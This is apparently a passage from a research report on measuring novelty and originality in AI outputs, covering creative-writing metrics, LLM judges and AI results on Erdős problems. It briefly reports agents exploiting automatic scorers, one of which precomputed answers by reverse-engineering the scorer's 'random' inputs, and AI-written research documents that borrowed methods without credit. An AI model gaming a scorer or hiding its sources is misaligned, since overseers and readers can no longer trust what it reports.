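*Time is a river that forgets its banks.*

The sentence "Time is a river that forgets its banks" has eight words and therefore five 4-grams. Suppose "time is a river" and "is a river that" occur in the training data and the other three don't. The sentence's novelty is then 3/5, or 60%.

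The result depends heavily on *n*. Every pair of neighbouring words in the sentence probably occurs somewhere in a large collection, so with *n* = 2 its novelty would be 0%. With *n* = 8, the sentence is a single 8-gram, so its novelty is 100% unless someone has already written it. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used runs of four to six words because shorter ones are almost never new and longer ones almost always are. Even within that range, the share of new *n*-grams in one set of reference answers rose from 36% for 4-grams to 80% for 6-grams.

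This count also misses paraphrases. "The hours are a stream with no memory of its shores" shares no 4-gram with the first sentence but expresses the same idea.

To count unseen n-grams, a program has to search the model's whole training text, which for the open model OLMo is 2.6 trillion tokens. An index such as infini-gram makes this practical by sorting every position in the text by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary orders its entries. A program can then find any phrase by repeatedly halving the sorted list, which takes about 40 steps.

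*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier uses of the method. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2 copied large chunks of its training text and had trouble staying coherent when its wording was very new. Lu and colleagues later introduced the Creativity Index, which scores a text's creativity largely by how many of its fragments are missing from a huge collection of text.

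The choice of collection can change the conclusion. Lu's team found that the Creativity Index fell when developers trained models on human preferences, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues found that n-gram novelty rose after similar training. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect the results differ because they searched the model's own training data, while Lu's team searched general internet text. But they had only one pair of models to compare, and outsiders can't repeat the check on leading commercial models.

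### Combining originality with quality

Shuffling the sentence about time into "banks its river a forgets time that is" probably makes all its 4-grams new. Random text gets the highest possible n-gram novelty, so difference from earlier text can't be enough on its own. Boden's definition of a creative idea implies the same, since it requires the idea to be valuable as well as new.

Padmakumar and colleagues therefore combine originality, the share of unseen n-grams, with a quality score between 0 and 1. They use the harmonic mean:

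novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

| Originality | Quality | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The ordinary average hardly distinguishes the two texts. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a very unusual text still scores low if it is nonsense.

The researchers applied this measure to story endings, single lines of poetry, and practical puzzles that require using everyday objects in unusual ways. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo base model scored below the reference answers on all three, by 8% on stories, 30% on poetry and 39% on puzzles. After instruction training, the same model scored above the reference answers on poetry but not on puzzles.

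Larger models usually scored higher, mostly because the quality of their output improved. A higher combined score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has moved further from its training data. Raising the sampling temperature increased originality throughout the range tested, but the combined score rose at first and then fell as the text got worse.

GPT-4o gave the quality scores, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62. That is decent agreement, but GPT-4o's mistakes still affect the combined measure.

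### Do expert writers agree with n-gram scores?

Saakyan and colleagues tested n-gram novelty against the judgment of 26 professional writers. The study used 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 that OLMo and OLMo-2 wrote from summaries of those passages. The writers marked whether short expressions made sense on their own, fitted the context, and were novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. The study and a small follow-up on newer models produced 8,618 annotations in total.

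The researchers used a refined n-gram score. For each word, a program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training data, then checks how often the word followed that run there. An expression scores high if its words rarely followed those runs.

The odds that a writer would call an expression creative nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty. But writers still judged expressions in the most novel quarter to be not creative about 91% of the time.

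The 91% is weaker evidence against the score than it seems. Writers marked only 7% of all the annotated expressions as novel, and there were too few creative ones to fill the top group of 3,928 judgments. Even a perfect measure would have left about 80% of that group uncreative. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, which is better evidence against the score. One of these expressions was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses very ordinary words to describe an emotionally absent partner.

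In the open models, the odds that an expression fitted its context also fell as its wording became more unusual, by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2 with each standard deviation of n-gram novelty. The human passages showed no such effect.

The follow-up covered only ten passages and found a similar but statistically insignificant tendency in GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, which have since been replaced. GPT-5 described blessings said in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is new, but a writer judged that it didn't fit.

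### Measuring distance between meanings

Evaluators can recognise a paraphrase by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the meaning of a word or text. A model produces these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, so it should be small for the two sentences about rivers and streams, even though they share no 4-gram.

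Evaluators can measure the distance between an output and earlier texts, or between the parts of a single output. The Divergent Association Task, a creativity test designed for people, uses the second method. People name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and their score is the average distance between the nouns, multiplied by 100.

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave semantic distance tests to 55 models. On the noun task, people averaged 78.4 and models averaged 81.1. A simple program that picked words by their embedding distance scored 94.1, so a high score isn't enough to show creativity.

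The noun task predicted how well models performed on three creative-writing benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. So it measures something relevant in language models, although a program can easily score well on it. But none of the tests predicted whether a model would give varied answers when asked the same question repeatedly. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the noun task but used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers.

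### Variety across many outputs

GPT-5.4's lists of nouns show how each output can look original while the whole set is nearly uniform. The same can happen with metaphors. If fifty people ask for a metaphor about time, one may get a river that forgets its banks, another a river that carries off our names, and the others more rivers. Each sentence contains new 4-grams, and the repetition is obvious only to someone who reads all fifty.

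*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts how many different answers a model gives in ten attempts. Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. A small model trained on 1,000 human judgments sorts the answers. It agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs, although an appendix gives 71%.

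GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers in ten attempts, and Claude 3 Opus gave 2.0. When asked for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o repeatedly recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Smaller models often gave more varied answers than larger ones in the same family, and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 averaged 6.7.

Variety alone can be misleading, as with n-grams, so the benchmark also has a score that includes quality. This score rates each answer from 1 to 10 and gives repeats zero. Each answer counts 80% as much as the one before, because fewer users will ask for another. Ten different answers rated 8 would score 8, while ten copies of one such answer would score 1.8. The tiny Llama model scored 2.8 on this measure, while the 405-billion-parameter version scored 3.4 despite giving only 3.2 different answers.

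Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the questions themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. But three leading models roughly matched the researchers when given their own earlier answers and asked for a different one each time. The low variety was therefore partly due to how the models were prompted. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are out of date. For some questions, such as medical ones, consistent answers are better than varied ones.

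In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to study repetition on a larger scale. They sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. In the best-known example, metaphors about time from 25 models seemed to fall into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers.

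To judge whether 0.8 is high, we need to know how similar answers would be without any unusual repetition. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but describe this only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang's experiments.

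Much of the similarity comes from answering the same request, but some of it remains unexplained. In a new sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models, 80.5% involved a river and only 13.6% involved a weaver, so one idea dominated and many others were rare. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

Neither team compared the models' answers with human answers to the same requests. People might use the river as a metaphor for time just as often as the models do, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of answers from online workers but didn't use it for comparison, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

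Their results also show why a wider spread of embeddings isn't proof of more ideas. Telling models to write as a poet who avoids clichés greatly increased the spread. Among the answers that a language model could sort by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas per topic, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance. Some of the extra spread may come from more varied wording, not new ideas.

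### Can a language model judge novelty?

An LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person, can in principle recognise both paraphrases and nonsense. The evidence on how well this works is mixed, but better for fiction than for research.

Saakyan and colleagues had five leading models of 2025 pick out the expressions that the study's writers had marked as novel. They scored the models with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the writers' choices that the model found and the share of the model's choices that the writers had also marked. GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100, compared with 10 for random picks. It was much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, scoring only 13.5.

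In 450 comparisons between passages by trained writers and passages by models, the number of novel expressions that GPT-5 found predicted experts' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index did, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

The largest test for research ideas is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Bao, Wu and colleagues gave 26 models the background and central question of recent papers and had them propose hypotheses. 6,749 scientists who had written those papers then returned 25,139 sets of ratings of the hypotheses. Three LLM judges used the same scale, and none had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on novelty or any other quality. At a correlation of 0.35, one set of ratings accounts for about 12% of the variance in the other.

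The researchers also checked how often automatic measures matched a scientist's judgment of which of two ideas was more novel. N-gram novelty and embedding distance did about as well as chance. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the scientists' ratings was right 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. As a rough comparison, pairs of conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

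Scientists rated an idea as less novel the more it resembled the hypotheses in their own papers, so those papers served as a reference set for the ratings. In Boden's terms, the ratings are closer to measuring what is new to one expert than what is new to everyone.

Bao's judges were models from 2025, but newer ones have similar problems. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 1,381 ideas that experts had scored from 1 to 5. The models' scores clustered towards the middle of the scale. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which introduced this set of ideas, found that models gave much the same reasons as the experts but quite different scores, so a convincing explanation doesn't guarantee that the score is right. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that small changes to the prompt cause large swings in a judge's accuracy, especially when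 some of the ideas come from language models.

LLM judges may also favour ideas that models wrote. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the research questions behind 746 computer science papers and had models write alternatives from the same background. LLM judges preferred the models' questions, while experts preferred those from the papers.

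Part of the judges' preference comes from the scoring, which compared the best of five model questions with a single question from the authors. If all six were equally good and there were no ties, the best of the five would win 83% of the time. The experts disagreed for a different reason. They found many of the models' questions too narrow or too close to a single earlier paper. LLM judges often missed these flaws, but came closer to the experts' view when asked about narrowness directly.

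*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. An LLM judge's ratings of one type of novelty had a correlation of 0.68 with the average of three human ratings, compared with 0.42 between people. This comparison favors the judge, since an average is less noisy than a single rating. But if 0.42 is the correlation between two individuals, we would expect one more person to have a correlation of about 0.54 with the average of three, which is still below the judge's 0.68.

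*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) found agreement with people similar to that of an earlier system, whose scores correlated with people's scores (0.42) about as well as two people's scores correlated with each other (0.41). In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with two annotators about 72% of the time on which of two proposals was more original. There were only 60 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be 60% or 80%.

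The type of comparison may explain some of the conflict. Bao's scientists compared ideas about a single question from their own work, where the differences are subtle and specialist knowledge matters most. Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can do.

An LLM judge is reasonable for comparing average novelty scores over many outputs of the same kind, if evaluators first check its scores against human ratings on a sample. It isn't reliable enough to decide whether a single idea is new, which takes a literature search, or whether models' ideas are more original than people's. Using a model to judge its own work is riskier still.

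### What each measure can show

None of these measures counts how often later work cites an output, which is a measure of influence.

| Measure | What it measures | Reference set | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram novelty | Share of word runs not seen before | Training data, or a large collection of web text | High scores for nonsense and paraphrases; low scores for new ideas in plain words |
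| Harmonic mean of originality and quality | New wording in a text that also does its job | Training data, plus a scoring guide for quality | Repeats the quality judge's mistakes; changes with the length of the runs |
| Embedding distance | Difference in meaning | Whichever texts the evaluator chooses, or other parts of the same output | A simple program can get top scores; different ideas on one topic look alike |
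| Number of different answers | Variety in repeated attempts | The model's other answers to the same request | Mistakes in sorting answers; says nothing about whether an answer is new to the world |
| Average similarity of answers | Repetition within or between models | Other answers to the same request | Mistakes a shared topic for a shared idea, especially without human answers to compare |
| LLM judge | Perceived novelty | What the judge learned in training, plus any earlier work in the prompt | Scores crowd together, change with the prompt and may favour text by models |

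## How can AI research be judged original or derivative?

AI research is derivative if its central idea already appears in earlier work. If a serious search doesn't find the idea, the research counts as original, but only provisionally, because the search may have missed an earlier paper. Derivative work can still be useful. For example, a derivative program may run ten times faster than the one it replaces.

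### What agents do when they improve a program

AI agents can now carry out small machine-learning projects without help, so there is plenty of finished work to judge. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a text search or improving how a model trains. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor program, an automatic scorer and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Every model attempted every task three times, and the researchers kept its best-scoring attempt at each task, which left 252 solutions.

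Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the solutions into eight categories, based on the code changes and the agent's own records. Five categories cover ordinary engineering: adjusting settings, changing the training data or reward, replacing a naive method with a textbook one, combining several known techniques, and searching for an answer and writing it into the program. The other three are exploiting the scorer, taking a novel approach, and a catch-all for work that failed or couldn't be classified.

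In the text search task, for example, one agent used the textbook method, an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Another built the same index and added about a dozen known refinements, which counted as stacking. Stacking was the largest category for every model and made up 111 of the 252 solutions (44%).

Sixteen solutions (6.3%) exploited the scorer. One task was to count the single-letter edits needed to turn one string into the other for each of a million pairs. An agent worked out how the scorer generated its "random" pairs, calculated all the answers during the warm-up, and looked them up during the timed run.

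Only three solutions (1.2%) kept the "novel" label after the researchers reviewed the candidates themselves:

- GLM-5.2 built a circuit that compares numbers without any spare bits. It combined gates that swap two bits under the control of a third with a standard way of writing logical functions.
- Kimi-K2.7-Code had to predict the next frame of a video. It estimated how each part of the picture was moving, shifted the last frame accordingly, and corrected what was left over.
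- LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored weights. It found a few bits in the layers that rescale signals, where a small change disrupts the whole network.

All three use familiar components. Li and colleagues count them as novel because each agent identified something about the task that the standard approach wouldn't suggest. They were therefore comparing each one with the usual methods for its task, not with the whole research literature. Estimating motion and shifting the last frame, for instance, is a long-established technique in video compression.

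The 1.2% is based on only three cases in 252, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.4%. The judge may have missed some novel solutions, because the researchers told it to choose an ordinary category when in doubt and checked only the solutions it called novel. Its instructions also gave an example of novelty very close to LongCat's idea, which may have made that idea easier to spot. Only the best-scoring attempts counted, so an original method that scored slightly worse than a well-tuned standard one would never have been judged.

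The tasks also gave agents no reason to risk hours on an untried idea, because each had an expert's reference solution and rewarded only the score. The study is good evidence that mid-2026 agents mostly improve programs by combining known techniques, but weaker evidence about what they would do if asked for a new idea.

### Do AI ideas survive being carried out?

Two earlier experiments did ask for new ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited over 100 language-processing researchers. Some wrote research proposals, and others reviewed these and a language model's proposals without knowing which were which. Reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human ideas 4.84.

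For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned 43 experts to carry out ideas from both groups. Each expert spent more than 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

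The fall in effectiveness scores is easy to explain, because a proposal can't show whether a method beats a simple alternative. The fall in novelty scores is more surprising, since the central idea should be much the same before and after the work. The first ratings probably reflected, in part, how new the proposals sounded. The study covered only 43 projects and used models from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different today, but comparing ratings from before and after the work is still a good way to check novelty scores.

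In a more recent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two machine-learning projects and had them do the research themselves. The agents handled all the engineering and finished the experiments, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and those researchers may have preferred their own approach.

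### Looking for unacknowledged sources

Reviewers may also overrate novelty because they don't suspect borrowing. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24% either restated the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed heavily from one. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers checked these findings. The AI-written documents did not credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching the copied ideas.

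The 24% figure comes from 50 documents, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. It also depends on how hard the experts searched. They could have missed a source, but they were unlikely to report a false match that the source's own author would confirm, so the true share is more likely to be above 24% than below it.

The detectors fail in a similar way to n-gram novelty measures, which miss paraphrases. An expert can recognise a borrowed method described in new words, but only in a field they know well.

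### Problems that were open only in name

A proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, but it can't check whether somebody else proved the result first. The clearest evidence of this comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, who published more than 1,500 papers and posed hundreds of open questions in them.

In early 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing these questions for his own use and put the list on a website, according to Quanta Magazine. By the end of October 2025, it had 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had by then found published solutions to ten problems that the site hadn't marked as solved. Scientific American later reported that about 100 problems had moved to the "solved" column with AI help since that October, mostly through similar literature searches.

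Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, made the most systematic early attempt on the list. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia includes a component that checks its own proofs, and 212 of its responses passed. Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and judged the other 200:

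- 137 were fundamentally wrong.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often because a literal reading of the statement made it trivial.
- 13 were correct and answered the intended question.

The last group then needed a literature search, which took longer than any other stage. The 13 problems ended up in four categories:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
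| Apparently the first full solution | 2 |
| Apparently the first solution to one part of the problem | 3 |
| Aletheia found a solution, and people later found another in the literature | 3 |
| Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution | 5 |

Five of the results seemed new and eight did not. The number that seemed new fell from nine because experts found earlier work, not because they found mistakes in the proofs. One of the rediscovered answers was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had settled an Erdős problem. Another problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese test for selecting Olympiad competitors.

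In the three cases of rediscovery, the researchers read Aletheia's reasoning and saw no sign that it had copied the published solution. But it could have absorbed the idea in training, directly or through some other text, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They describe their count of five as an upper bound on novelty and find it plausible that people had discovered all five solutions before without thinking them worth publishing. Their experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

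### Why 13 in 700 is not a success rate

In their survey of AI in formal mathematics, *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain why Aletheia's 13 successes on 700 problems don't mean that it solves 1.9% of open problems. The 13 include problems for which Aletheia found somebody else's solution instead of proving the result itself. The 700 were labeled "open", but nobody has confirmed that they are.

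On Bloom's site, that label roughly means that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. Aletheia's run showed that at least eight of the 700 already had solutions, and nobody knows how many more do. Other problems had faulty statements. People also didn't check the 488 responses that Aletheia's checker rejected, some of which may have been right.

Even five in 692, or 0.7%, would be a misleading measure of ability, because the problems vary enormously in difficulty. Specialists have failed to solve some of them for decades, while nobody has tried to solve others. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia solved had remained open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could have solved any of them easily.

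Other collections have the same weakness. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, dropped a problem after a second review found its answer in the literature. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a library of unsolved problems written in Lean, includes easy special cases to catch faulty statements. If a model disproves a special case that should be true, a definition is probably wrong.

### What the Erdős wiki records

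After the burst of interest in Bloom's site, the mathematician Terence Tao started a wiki to keep track of AI contributions. Jiang and colleagues counted the problems in each of its categories, using the final data from 30 June 2026:

| Wiki category | Problems | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Little human involvement, and no comparable earlier work found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | Little human involvement, but comparable work turned up afterwards |
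| AI building on literature | 37 | Little human involvement, with comparable work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | AI looked for earlier or related work |
| Formalisation | 184 | AI translated a proof or result into a formal language |
| Rewriting | 9 | AI helped with the writing |
| Computation | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

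These categories are better than "solved by AI" because they separate human involvement from earlier literature. But the numbers aren't counts of solved problems, because the categories overlap and the entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results. The wiki also doesn't give the number of failed attempts.

The first two rows give a rough idea of how often an apparently new result turns out to have a precedent. Assuming the rows don't overlap, AI worked largely alone on 81 problems with no comparable work known at the start, and people later found such work for 24 of them, or about 30%. Further searching can only raise this share, because an entry moves from the first row to the second whenever someone finds an old paper.

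### Problem 728 and the limits of a literature search

The history of Erdős Problem #728 shows how a result can be new while its method is not. The problem asks how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! exactly, where "!" denotes a factorial, a product such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof and its history.

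On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro had written informally and Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic, had translated into Lean. But the problem's wording was vague, and people on the site's forum decided that the proof settled only one reading. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument would extend to the reading they preferred. It answered that it would, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof. Tao supported the view that the AI systems had done this on their own. A forum member with a record of finding earlier proofs of supposedly new results searched the literature and found none for this one.

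The proof depends on a classical fact about carrying digits. Let C(2*m*, *m*) be the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. The number of times a prime *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) equals the number of carries when you add *m* to itself in base *p*. For example, adding 5 to itself in base two, 101 + 101 = 1010, takes two carries, and C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 2 exactly twice.

The original problem reduces to finding an *m* for which C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*), where *k* = *a* + *b* − *n*. An *m* works if doubling it produces many carries in every small prime base and none of the numbers from *m* + 1 to *m* + *k* is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. Counting the values of *m* that break either condition shows that they are too few to fill the range from *M* to 2*M* when *M* is large, so a suitable *m* must exist.

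Carl Pomerance had used the same connection between carries and random-looking digits in a 2015 paper on a closely related question. When forum members asked him about the new proof, he replied on 11 January that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his own argument. He then did so in a note, reaching a slightly stronger conclusion than the first version of the AI proof. Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the AI's argument closely follows earlier human work.

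The theorem therefore seems to be new, but its central idea was already in the literature, which makes the proof a derivative contribution. The proof was still useful, because modified versions of its argument also covered problems 729 and 401, which AI systems solved within the week. Recognising the debt to Pomerance took someone who knew the method well, since a search for the exact theorem would not have revealed it.

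### Fixed tests on unsolved problems

Announcements of successes leave out the failures, so they can't show how often a model solves an open problem. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a 2026 lecture in which Tao makes this complaint, as well as complaints about undisclosed costs, human guidance and overlap with earlier literature. Their benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath Erdős, is a response to the complaint about unreported failures.

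Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open on his site. Each had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. A model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human help, and it had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. Successes can therefore be compared with a known number of attempts. Because the problems are well known, it is also much less likely that an old paper contains an unnoticed solution.

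GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, settling two of the 68 problems. With so few successes, its true rate on problems like these could be from under 1% to about 10%. At $300 an attempt, the expected cost of each solution is roughly $10,000.

Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, but the attempt cost $405 and so didn't count. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős believed that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like.

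Further attempts with bigger budgets raised Astra's total to five solved conjectures. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving any.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe the capability as new and limited because only the newest model showed it. Astra solved its two benchmark problems in all ten attempts, so those successes weren't luck. The evidence that older models lacked the ability is weaker, because each had only one attempt per problem. A model that could solve each problem half the time would fail both a quarter of the time.

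An AI that solves an open problem can't have copied a complete published solution, but its idea may still not be original. Bloom points out that even a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. He has summarised the five solutions informally but says that mathematicians haven't yet properly digested them. His first impression is that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, which at least suggests that Astra wasn't reproducing one stored proof.

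A project called First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so a model can't have seen the contributor's proof. Expert referees grade the submissions without knowing which system wrote them. Jiang and colleagues report that in the second round, seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that was nearly flawless or needed only minor revisions. That count combines the results of four systems, so it isn't the score of any one system. Several members of Jiang's team helped to build one of the four.

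In the third round, released in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. ProofCouncil reached the pass mark for correctness on nine of ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra on seven. Scoring attribution is an improvement because it checks whether a proof credits the work it relies on. But the contributors had already proved these results, so the test measures whether a system can find a proof that is new to it, which Boden would call P-creativity, not whether it can find something new to mathematics.

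### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

People sometimes dispute whether a result is new because they compare it with different earlier work. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the better ones, had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. DeepMind presented 48 as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

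Readers soon pointed to older algorithms that did as well or better. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had published a method based on the identity

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so a program can calculate them once and reuse them. For 4 × 4 matrices, each of the 16 entries in the answer needs two mixed products, which makes 32. The reusable products add eight for each matrix, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

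These methods have a restriction that AlphaEvolve's doesn't. Winograd's identity works only if *xy* = *yx*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. Such an algorithm is mainly used to multiply large matrices by splitting each one into 16 blocks and treating each block as a number. AlphaEvolve's method still works on the blocks. For two 64 × 64 matrices, applying it at three levels takes 48³ = 110,592 multiplications, compared with 49³ = 117,649 for Strassen's method and 135,168 for Winograd's identity used directly.

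So someone had already multiplied 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, but apparently nobody had done so with a method that also works on blocks of complex numbers. The qualifier "of complex numbers" is necessary because DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had reached 47 in 2022 for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The new result is original in a narrower sense than a headline about beating a 56-year-old record suggests. Later in 2025, mathematicians found a 48-multiplication method that works on blocks without needing complex numbers.

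An automatic check can confirm that the 48 products give the right answer, but it can't determine which older algorithms belong in the comparison. Anyone who claims a record should therefore state the conditions under which it holds.

### Can a recombination be original?

The unit-distance result is a harder test of what "original" means. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge is one unit from four others, which gives about 2*n* pairs.

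A finer grid gives more pairs. If one unit is five grid steps, each point has 12 partners. Four lie straight along the rows and columns, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about 6*n* pairs. If one unit is 65 steps, each point has 36 partners. Well-chosen distances keep raising the number of partners, but extremely slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

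On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the conjecture. The problem looks like one in geometry, but the counterexample uses algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers.

Every main ingredient of the result was old. Mathematicians had developed the number theory for other purposes, and the problem had been open for 80 years. The connection between them wasn't entirely new either, because Erdős's grid already depends on which whole numbers are sums of two squares, a standard topic in the same theory. Someone determined to call the result derivative could describe it as replacing one number system with a richer one.

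But problem 728 also combined old ingredients, and the two cases are very different. Pomerance could reach that result within days by extending his own method. The unit-distance conjecture was famous and had many papers and partial results, but nobody working on it had found the counterexample. Bloom had criticised the use of his site to measure AI progress, partly because so many of the solved problems were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom nevertheless describe the solutions to the unit-distance problem and two other well-known ones as a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research.

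Recombining known ideas doesn't seem to rule out originality, which depends on whether anyone had already combined them in the same way for the same purpose, rather than on where they came from. Tao has spoken of the degree to which earlier literature "contaminates" a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution, and towards the other, it combines known results in ways that can amount to real research.

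Solving a famous problem doesn't prove that the idea behind the solution is original. Experts may all have overlooked something simple, especially if most of them were trying to prove a statement that was false. The idea is more likely to be original if specialists search earlier work thoroughly and can't find the key step, and if they can use that step to solve other problems, though both take time to establish.

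An original result also doesn't show how reliably a system can produce others. OpenAI announced one success. The fixed-budget run began three months later and used a newer model on equally serious problems. It produced two successes in 68 attempts.

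## Why do counts of new outputs mislead about cumulative progress?

Astra had two successes in 68 attempts, but most totals of AI output don't come from a fixed number of attempts. Developers announce how many crystals, proofs or programs a system has produced, and readers can easily take a large number as a sign of fast progress.

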